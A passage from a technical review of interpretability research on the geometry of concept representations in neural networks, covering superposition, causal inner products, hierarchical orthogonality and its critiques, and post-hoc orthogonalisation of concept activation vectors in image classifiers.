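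Similarly, a two-dimensional map of the Wikipedia word directions at width 200 showed clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and proper names. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own area. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but became stronger again when the researchers added weight decay. Such maps can make clusters look more distinct than they are, though two other mapping methods also showed these clusters.

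The months formed a circle in a network of width 1,000. In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and applying PCA directly to the word data produces the same circle. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, so the network does not need a ReLU to separate them. But a linear decoder can also recover frequent words whose directions barely overlap, so this result does not show that the months' overlap helps. The comparison of "Christmas" with and without its usual context is better evidence that overlap helps.

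Filtering remained important for most words. In a network of width 800, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,400 or so met neither definition of superposition.

As the layer widened further, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X still formed an ordered curve. The months appear more often, so the network benefits more from giving them separate dimensions. As with the formal and polite emails, the activations for "January" and "February" remain correlated even when their directions are perpendicular.

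The older and newer accounts therefore agree that even correlated features become perpendicular when a layer has enough dimensions for every feature. Forcing features to be perpendicular should do the most damage when the layer has too few dimensions and the network relies on the overlap between features.

A network can also arrange concepts sensibly while representing some of them poorly. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed them near the words they usually accompany but stored little about whether each one was present.

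Prieto and colleagues found the same kinds of structure in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, a task closer to the original compression task than to ordinary language modelling.

### Closeness without direct co-occurrence

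*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that the circle of months follows from word statistics in a simple embedding model. The proof assumes that how often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends only on the interval between them. Each row of the co-occurrence matrix then repeats the row above, shifted by one month, so the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings reproduce the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which here are the slowest waves, with one cycle per year. Plotting the sine against the cosine gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models too, with a circle for the months and an open curve for historical years.

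They then removed all 144 entries for pairs of months from the co-occurrence statistics for English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, though the researchers left "May" out of the plot. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August" than with "December". There are enough of these words to place the months even without the entries for pairs of months.

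Two concepts can therefore end up close together even if they never appear together in the data, as long as they appear with similar words. Deleting every sentence that mentions both would probably not separate them.

### Features that code a value

Some circles do not come from correlations. Networks that learn addition modulo 113, where 112 + 2 gives 1, also arrange the numbers in circles. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no two numbers were correlated.

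They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. In the bag-of-words network, the circle consists of twelve presence-coding features with overlapping directions. The addition network has two value-coding features, a sine and a cosine, and the numbers lie on a circle because the sine and cosine of an angle are always the coordinates of a point on a circle.

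To test the idea on a map, they trained a network to work out the compass direction between pairs of US cities. A linear probe fitted to the vectors of some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. They then kept only the value-coding directions, replacing more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages. In a separate test, they removed only those directions. The table shows the accuracy in each case.

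| Condition | Directions between cities | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks evidently use these directions to do the tasks. Making the latitude and longitude axes perpendicular would not harm the map, but making the vectors for the *cities* perpendicular would destroy it, because a probe fitted to some cities could no longer predict where the others are.

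It can be hard to tell which kind of feature a language model uses. Its circle of months may come from correlations in text, but the model may also use the circle to work out which month is five months after November. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features' arrangement matches how often they occur together, though they leave more complex cases to future research.

### What a list of directions leaves out

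*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating features as independent directions discards information about how they are related. It calls interference *incidental* when unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions because they rarely appear together, and *structural* when features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions, are designed to undo both kinds of overlap.

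One example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, with 120 degrees between each pair. "Heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane. A method that returns five separate vectors does not identify which three belong to one game and which two to another. One could recover the groups from the angles between the vectors, but they would be hard to spot among thousands of features in arbitrary order.

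Ivanov and colleagues therefore use the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = Σ w_i w_iᵀ,

which is the same whatever order the features are in. In the example, F multiplies vectors in the triangle's plane by 1.5 and vectors along the coin's axis by 2. These two subspaces are its eigenspaces. The "spectral measure" of a feature shows how its squared length divides between them. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane and "heads" entirely on the axis, so the two cannot interfere. Dividing a feature's squared length by its eigenvalue gives its share of a dimension, which is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads". The five shares add up to 3, the width of the layer.

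Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the shares add up to the full width, each feature lies in a single eigenspace. This was nearly true in all 3,200 toy networks they trained, but they have not checked it in language models.

Their method describes how features are arranged but doesn't explain why. The original toy models formed the same triangles and opposite pairs from statistically independent features, so a triangle could represent rock, paper and scissors, or three unrelated concepts packed together to save space.

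### When the correlations change

Constructive interference can cause errors when the usual correlations don't hold. For example, an input with January at 1 and every other month at 0 breaks the seasonal pattern. The two-dimensional network for the months reconstructs January as 0.17 and February and December as 0.14 each, so the output barely shows which month it was. The low value for "Christmas" on its own is a similar error in a trained network. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that interference will match the signal less well in texts whose correlations differ from those in training.

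Prieto and colleagues' network may also be less flexible than a language model, because it has to read each feature with the same vector it uses to write it. Shi and colleagues show how much this can matter for a linear decoder, using five uncorrelated features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. The total squared error is 7.5 times the variance of one feature if the read and write vectors are the same, and 3 times if they can differ. A network with separate read vectors might therefore handle overlap differently, which Prieto and colleagues leave to future work.

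Methods for reading concepts from a network can also depend on correlations in their training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested these methods on new combinations of concepts. For example, the training data might pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, while the test pairs the first with the third. A linear probe that works perfectly on the training combinations can fail on the new one. Sparse autoencoders also failed, mainly because many of the directions they had learned were wrong.

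The activations still contained enough information to identify the new combinations. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions and ran a new search for the few concepts that best explained each activation, they recovered the new combinations almost perfectly. But they knew the true directions only because they had generated the data. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the directions, usually from text in which the familiar combinations dominate.

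## Changing the inner product so that unrelated concepts become orthogonal

Changing the inner product can make overlapping directions, like those for "December" and "Christmas", orthogonal without retraining the network, because the angle between two vectors depends on the inner product used to measure it. If no direction in a set is a linear combination of the others, some inner product makes them all orthogonal. We therefore learn little about a model by finding such an inner product, unless there is an independent reason to use it. Researchers at the University of Chicago have proposed such a reason, based on which concepts can vary separately.

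### Training does not determine the angles

An inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix. Suppose M is instead the inverse of the covariance matrix from the whitening example:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].

Changing the inner product changes the angles between vectors without changing the vectors themselves. The coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal under the dot product. Under Σ⁻¹, their inner product is −0.8/0.36 and each has squared length 1/0.36, so their cosine is −0.8. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 1) have a cosine of 0.62 under the dot product but are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹.

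In a language model's last step, the training objective gives no reason to prefer one ruler. The model represents the text so far, x, by a vector λ(x), and each token y in its vocabulary by an output vector γ(y), also known as an unembedding. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A, and every λ(x) by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves all these dot products unchanged. The two versions of the model produce the same text and have the same training loss, but the angles between their output vectors differ. Queries and keys have the same ambiguity. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

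### Concepts that can vary separately

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses the meanings of concepts to choose an inner product. It calls two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A *causal inner product* makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

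Separability, like Roth and colleagues' criterion for disentanglement, depends on which combinations of concepts are possible, however rare, so many concepts that people associate with each other are separable. For example, softness and kindness are separable because a soft voice can be unkind. A causal inner product would therefore make their directions orthogonal, even though people's ratings of the two are correlated.

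In this account, each concept has a read direction and a write direction. For the male-to-female concept, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") should be parallel, and their shared direction is the read direction. Projecting λ(x) onto it gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor. The difference λ("She is the monarch of England,") − λ("He is the monarch of England,") is a write direction. Adding it to λ(x) makes female words more likely without changing the language. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's write direction has a positive dot product with its own read direction and a zero dot product with the read direction of every concept separable from it, as in the dual basis for the emails.

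A causal inner product, defined by a matrix M, matches the direction used to read a concept with the direction used to write it. Multiplying the read direction by M gives the write direction. Word pairs that differ in the concept are enough to estimate the read direction, and therefore to construct a steering vector.

### From separability to the inverse covariance

One could look for M by estimating thousands of concept directions and solving for the matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal, but this would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Each word in the vocabulary counts once, however common it is in text. The derivation then takes four steps:

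1. Take as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, with read directions that form a basis. Scale each direction to length one under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. Since they are orthogonal under M, GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The columns of MG are the write directions. By assumption, the words' projections onto them are uncorrelated, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
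3. Combining the two equations gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. Setting D to the identity gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Park and colleagues say they have no principle for making the choice in step 4. This choice affects the angles between mixtures of the selected concepts, but not whether the concepts themselves are orthogonal.

Using this inner product is the same as whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Concept whitening applies the same operation inside a classifier and so changes the network, while this inner product changes only how the vectors are measured.

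Park and colleagues tested the inner product in LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, such as male to female, singular to plural and English to French. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the words in 4 to 63 pairs. When they left a pair out of the average, its difference still tended to point the same way as the others for every concept except thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats". Most concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another, but the ten verb concepts overlapped, as did the four changes of language. Capitalisation also overlapped with three of the language changes, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. A word's capitalisation and its language can vary separately, so strictly they should not overlap.

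The ordinary dot product did surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. However, it gave the direction from frequent to infrequent words a high similarity to many separable concepts, and the causal inner product reduced these similarities. The causal inner product also increased some similarities. The English-to-French direction had a low cosine similarity with the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions under the ordinary dot product, but a high one under the causal inner product. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still did.

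In a steering test, Park and colleagues added the male-to-female write direction to λ(x) for texts such as "Long live the". As they added more of it, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" over "king" stayed the same, as they should. This result is less independent evidence than it seems, because the test measures the same inner products again. Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds of word y1 over word y0 by exactly v · (γ(y1) − γ(y0)), whatever the text, since there are no later layers to alter the effect.

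Whitening may be useful for reasons other than orthogonality. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's output vectors found no meaningful features until the vectors were whitened. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured how much whitening amplifies the weak directions of image embeddings. In the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, the strongest 95 directions carried about two-thirds of the average squared length. Whitening gives every direction an equal share, which reduces the share of these 95 to 95/768, or 12%.

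### Why a parent is orthogonal to the difference between parent and child

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts, and to hierarchies such as animal, bird and parrot.

Park and colleagues also require that steering a model by adding the "animal" vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of birds relative to mammals. If it favoured birds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird". Every animal word must therefore have the same projection onto the "animal" vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. With a suitable origin, all other words have a projection of zero. Park and colleagues then set the vector's length equal to the projection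 of the animal words. Giving each concept's vector a definite length makes it meaningful to subtract one concept from another.

The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal represents what distinguishes birds from other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must leave that distinction alone, so

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

Park and colleagues call this *hierarchical orthogonality*. It does not make "animal" and "bird" orthogonal. Suppose ℓ_animal has length 3 and the refinement that turns "animal" into "bird" has length 4. Since the two are perpendicular, ℓ_bird has length 5, and its cosine with ℓ_animal is 3/5, or 0.6. If the refinement for "mammal" also has length 4 and is perpendicular to the one for "bird", the cosine between "bird" and "mammal" is 9/25, or 0.36. Related concepts stay similar because they share the "animal" component.

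This handles entailment better than perpendicular axes for "tiger" and "animal" would, because one can keep "animal" fixed and change which animal it is. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that interpretability tools should look for "animal" and "bird minus animal", which are orthogonal, instead of "animal" and "bird", which are hard to separate. Later work on sparse autoencoders used penalties based on this idea.

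### The WordNet experiments

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. A concept's words include the words of every concept below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". The researchers whitened the output vectors, which have 2,048 dimensions, and estimated each concept's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis. This method finds a direction along which the concept's words lie far from the average word and close to one another.

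To check that these vectors captured more than the words used to fit them, the researchers fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and projected the held-out 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for others, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' average also fell to about 0.

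They then added the vector for a contrast between two parent concepts, such as plant to animal. They measured how the log-odds changed for word pairs from the parents and for word pairs from two narrower concepts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
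| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly changed on average, as the theory predicts, but individual pairs of words did. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation was 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds of a particular reptile over a particular mammal by more than three. These vectors were also fitted to all the words, including the test words.

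To test hierarchical orthogonality, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines were close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and the results for verbs and for LLaMA-3 8B were similar. With the ordinary inner product, the cosines for Gemma were not close to zero.

### Nonsense categories give the same picture

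Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that we can learn almost nothing about language models from these patterns. They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. Both sets produced right angles like those for animals, as did replacing the trained output vectors with random numbers.

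Part of their explanation is that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. They argue that whitening pushes the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. If a layer had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal to each other.

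They illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". These categories mean nothing, yet they satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. With vectors of length one, take (a + b + c)/3 for "blegg" and a for "lant". The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the squared length of the "blegg" vector, so

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

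(Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, for which the result would be −2, but the average is closer to Park and colleagues' definition.)

The cosine is near zero because the child category's words are a subset of the parent's. High dimensionality alone would not produce this result. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference between the two would be −0.71. Park and colleagues show that the same result appears for any nested lists of random, nearly perpendicular word vectors. For example, "dog, sandwich, running" could be a child of "dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond". Since WordNet's categories are nested by definition, the original test could have succeeded even with random word vectors.

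### The reply and the new controls

Park, replying to an earlier version of the critique, agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines. A revised version added three controls:

- **Random parents.** Replacing each parent with a randomly chosen concept moved the cosines far from zero, so the pattern is not just a general property of high-dimensional space.
- **Shuffled words.** Shuffling the output vectors among the words kept the cosines near zero. This confirmed that nested lists are enough to produce the pattern.
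- **Broken nesting.** Each concept's vector was estimated from its own random 70% of words, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors, but with shuffled vectors they moved to around −0.2.

The broken nesting is the most informative control. With random, perpendicular word vectors, a parent and child share fewer words after sampling, which lowers their dot product relative to the parent's squared length. If the child has half as many words as the parent, the expected cosine is about −0.24. For real animal words, the cosine stays near zero because the words share a component, which is present in the average of any large sample of them. The control therefore shows that trained models place words from the same category in the same region, which is not true of random vectors. This finding is weaker than the claim that the model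 keeps "animal" separate so that it can change which animal a text is about.

The other disagreement was about opposites. Golechha and colleagues plotted joy words and found them at right angles to sadness, though they had expected the two to point in opposite directions. They argue that an inner product with this effect would prevent steering both ways along the same direction. Park pointed out that the plot used the vectors for "sadness" and for all emotions, without estimating one for "joy". When that vector was included, the cosine was 0.22 between "sadness" and "joy", and 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference between the two. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore did not hold for this pair, but the theory does not require it to, because neither emotion is a kind of the other.

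The vectors for joy and sadness can have a positive cosine even though the emotions are opposites, because each vector compares an emotion with the average word in the vocabulary, and words for joy and sadness are both emotion words. As with formal and informal emails, one can steer toward joy by adding the "joy" vector minus the "sadness" vector, and toward sadness by subtracting that difference. Subtracting the "joy" vector alone would make the text less about joy without necessarily making it sad. Golechha and colleagues are therefore right that one should not treat the separate vectors as two ends of a scale, but this does not rule out steering in both directions.

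### Word statistics as a simpler explanation

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) suggest why the real vectors pass the controls. Words closer in the WordNet hierarchy appear near each other more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". In a small hierarchy of organisms, each extra step between two words reduces the strength of their association to about 29% of its previous value.

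They prove that word embeddings built from such statistics separate by category, with the broadest divisions first. In the organism hierarchy, the second principal component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma 2B's output vectors showed the same order, with or without whitening.

Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' test to Gemma and to artificial embeddings calculated only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines were close to zero in both, and shuffling the parents moved them further from zero. The artificial embeddings did not come from a model trained to predict words, so their near-orthogonality cannot have arisen because it helps a model change one concept at a time. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real and may be useful, but that it does not arise because it is useful.

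The pattern also seems to depend on the setting. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the same kind of estimator to texts about mathematical structures, using the whitened activations of two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. Across 120 pairs in which one concept is a special case of the other, the cosine between the parent and the difference between child and parent was −0.67 to −0.68, when it should have been zero. For unrelated concepts it was −0.70. If the vectors were equally long, a child and its parent would have a cosine of only 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for unrelated concepts. Whitening had left the related concepts almost as far apart as the unrelated ones. Ratios computed from the vectors were no better than chance at indicating which concept contained the other.

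The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Park and colleagues studied output vectors for single words, where the parent concept's word list includes all of the child's words. They say that their whitening method works only for the final layer and that the geometry of earlier layers is an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that each concept must also correspond to a single token, so the method cannot represent "Babe Ruth", whose name takes more than one token, as a kind of baseball player. Golechha and colleagues add that it is unclear how to define concepts such as truthfulness with pairs of single words.

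### Discarding concepts that are not orthogonal enough

The idea that distinct concepts should be orthogonal has influenced practical tools. *Deciphering Personalization* (Wang and Gao, 2025) describes FineXL, a method for explaining how a customised image generator differs from the original. An explanation might be that the new model's pictures are much more vivid and slightly more abstract.

FineXL generates images with both models and averages the differences between their embeddings. A vision-language model compares pairs of images and suggests words for the differences. FineXL finds a vector for each word by adding the word to a set of prompts and measuring how their text embeddings change. It then goes through the words one at a time and discards a word as redundant if the sum of its cosines with the words already kept exceeds a threshold. It expresses the difference between the models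 as a weighted sum of the remaining vectors and reports the weights as scores.

This works well for synonyms such as "vivid" and "vibrant", which would otherwise compete for the same score. Wang and Gao report that FineXL improved the accuracy of explanations by 56% over the baselines when a model had changed in one respect, and at least halved the error when it had changed in several. These figures are for the whole method, so they do not measure the filter's contribution.

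But the filter does not follow from Park and colleagues' theory. Wang and Gao use ordinary cosines between embeddings, and the theory makes no predictions about those. Even under a causal inner product, similar vectors need not be redundant. "Bird" and "animal" should overlap, for example, although they mean different things. Adding up the cosines also hides differences between words. A word with a cosine of 0.1 to each of eight retained words gets the same total as a word with a cosine of 0.8 to just one of them, though only the second is a near-synonym. A word with cosines of 0.8 and −0.8 to two retained words gets a total of zero, so the filter treats it as completely distinct.

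The result also depends on the order of the suggestions. Impressionist pictures are one kind of painterly picture. If "painterly" comes first and the two vectors are similar enough, FineXL discards "impressionist", so the explanation omits the more specific description of what changed.

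## Orthogonalising concept vectors after training: beards, neckties and timestamps

FineXL discards some overlapping concept vectors. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) instead keep all the vectors and turn them away from each other. They work with trained image classifiers and call two concepts entangled if their vectors point in similar directions. Their method changes only the vectors used to measure or edit concepts and leaves the classifier fixed, so its activations and predictions stay the same.

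### How to fit a concept vector

The usual method for finding a concept vector comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a vector for "striped", one runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network and records one layer's activations. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

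This gives a read direction. To estimate a write direction instead, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) turned the problem around in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their "Pattern-CAV" predicts the activations from the label, by minimising

‖Z − t wᵀ − a‖².

Each row of Z contains one image's activations, t lists the labels (1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it), w is the concept vector, and a is a baseline shared by all images. The best w is half the difference between the average activations of images with the concept and those without it. Erogullari and colleagues start from these vectors.

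### Why "beard" and "necktie" come out alike

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so a vector fitted to either label also partly represents being male.

Suppose half the faces are men's. A fifth of the men have beards and a fifth wear neckties, independently of each other, and no woman has either. Suppose also that the network stores "necktie", "beard" and "male" along perpendicular directions of length one. All the faces with neckties are then male, compared with 44% of the others, and 20% of them have beards, compared with 9% of the others. The difference of group means for "necktie" is therefore

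necktie + 0.56 male + 0.11 beard.

The difference for "beard" is the same with the two words swapped, and the two vectors have a cosine of 0.40. As with the formal and polite emails, the overlap comes entirely from the choice of examples, and here more than half of it comes from a third concept.

One remedy is to choose better images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of images *without* the concept can substantially change what a CAV means. In the example, using only images of men, some with neckties and some without, gives the necktie direction exactly. Regressing the activations on all the labels at once, as Zhou and Gerych do, also works.

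Some overlaps in CelebA are of a different kind. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are also close together, but a smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so these labels partly describe the same facial movement.

### The penalty

Erogullari and colleagues fit all the vectors together. They make the vectors the rows of a matrix C and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

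where L_CAV is the Pattern-CAV loss. If the vectors have length one, CCᵀ is the table of their cosines, with ones on the diagonal. The penalty adds up the squares of all the other entries. A pair with a cosine of 0.40 appears twice in the table, so it contributes 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. The weight α determines how much orthogonality matters compared with fitting the activations.

In the example, a strong penalty on "beard" and "necktie" alone would make the two vectors perpendicular without isolating either concept. The new necktie vector would still contain 0.45 units of maleness for each unit of necktie, down from 0.56. If the penalty also covers "male", the best-fitting perpendicular vectors are the three true directions. This works whenever the correlated concepts all have labels and the network stores them as perpendicular vectors of equal length. If the true directions are not perpendicular,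 the penalty moves correct vectors away from them.

A second version of the penalty changes the weight of chosen pairs by multiplying their cosines by β before squaring. With β = 100, those pairs count 10,000 times as much as the rest. A β below 1 relaxes the penalty, which would let "beard" and "moustache" stay close. Erogullari and colleagues suggest targeting the pairs with the highest correlations or cosines. But neither measure separates the pair "beard" and "necktie" from the pair "smiling" and "high cheekbones", so someone still has to decide which overlaps are errors.

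### What happened to the vectors

Erogullari and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair in CelebA. In the last convolutional layer, they fitted a vector for each of the dataset's 40 labels. They repeated the experiment with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, labelled by type of beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. In their version, 70% of the birds with a given beak had a particular tail, and the other 30% had one of the two remaining tails.

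A concept's orthogonality was defined as one minus its average absolute cosine similarity with the other concepts. After 300 passes through the data, the vectors were almost or completely orthogonal for both datasets and both networks. AUROC was calculated by scoring each image with its projection onto the concept vector. Average AUROC changed little. In most runs it rose at first, then declined gradually and settled at a slightly lower level.

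In a separate test on CelebA, the researchers started from random vectors and varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Small values raised average AUROC slightly compared with no penalty. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 made the vectors completely orthogonal and still improved AUROC. At larger values, AUROC collapsed.

Erogullari and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty overwhelming the fit and leaving random orthogonal directions. But many sets of 40 vectors are perfectly orthogonal, and even with a very large α, the set with the lowest loss fits about as well as the best of them. The collapse therefore probably happened because training failed to find this set, and it does not measure how much harm orthogonality itself does.

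Individual concepts also changed in ways the average doesn't show. In the VGG16 network trained on CelebA, AUROC rose most for "Pale Skin", fell most for "Young" and barely changed for "Black Hair". The original vectors had formed two blocks, one of concepts associated with women and one of concepts associated with men. In each block, some concepts became easier to read and others harder.

### Heatmaps, neckties and timestamps

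Erogullari and colleagues used heatmaps to trace each concept's score back to the pixels that contributed to it. Blond hair and neckties rarely occur together in CelebA, and with the original vectors, the presence of one lowered the score for the other. After orthogonalisation, the heatmaps still highlighted the correct regions, but this negative effect was much weaker. The activations were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the vectors.

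The next test used the vectors to change images. A diffusion autoencoder encodes a face as a list of numbers and can generate a new face from an altered list. The researchers fitted vectors to these encodings and added the necktie vector in increasing amounts. The original vector added moustaches and eyeglasses along with neckties, while the orthogonalised vector added neckties and changed the face much less. This suggests that the model can draw a necktie without adding a moustache, but the evidence is a small number of example faces.

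The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with an artificial shortcut. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. A VGG16 classifier learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair, so it did badly on a test set in which every image had a timestamp. The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut by subtracting the timestamp component from the classifier's activations as it ran.

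With the original vector, accuracy on the timestamped images improved only slightly, and accuracy on clean images fell sharply. This is probably because the difference of group means largely reflects blond hair, so removing it also removes what the classifier is supposed to detect. Roughly one CelebA face in six is blond, so about 94% of the images with timestamps would be blond, compared with 11% of those without. The orthogonalised vector, fitted with α = 1 and β = 100, gave good accuracy on both test sets.

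This shows that orthogonalisation can make a vector more useful for editing a network. But the researchers created the correlation themselves, between unrelated things, so the experiment does not show what happens to concepts that overlap because they are related.

### Does "Young" still mean young?

Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for whether a vector points in the right direction, but Pahde and colleagues had already found a case where a higher AUROC did not mean a better direction. They inserted known concepts, such as timestamps, into images and measured how the activations changed, which gave them the true write direction. Classifier CAVs had the higher AUROC, but Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of VGG16.

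A vector can therefore become better for reading but worse for writing, as the orthogonalised vectors did in the second email example. This may also explain why AUROC rises at small α.

High accuracy does not show that a vector represents the right concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in a ResNet50 network. They collected the images that each CAV had wrongly identified as containing the object, and fitted a second CAV using only these images as positive examples. The second "horse" vector was therefore fitted without any images of horses. These second vectors still recognised the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for each object was 0.62. Much of what a "horse" vector detects may therefore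 be background, such as grass and hay.

The same study offers some support for orthogonalisation. The CAV for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation. When the researchers removed the CAV's component along the vector fitted to mistakes, images generated to match the resulting vector showed much less of both. But they knew this second vector represented mistakes, whereas Erogullari and colleagues' penalty discourages overlap with every other concept, whether or not that overlap is a mistake.

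This matters for "Young" because CelebA also labels grey hair, baldness, a receding hairline, bags under the eyes and a double chin, all of which people use to judge age. The penalty requires the "Young" vector to be orthogonal to the vectors for all of these features. The resulting vector may still track age through unlabelled signs, such as wrinkles, or it may track something that has no name.

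The AUROC for "Young" may have fallen because its direction lost information about age, or because it no longer reflects things that merely accompany youth in photographs of celebrities. Zhou and Gerych found that directions based on group means predicted their concepts better than orthogonalised ones (an average AUROC of 0.907 versus 0.868), because group means can exploit correlated concepts.

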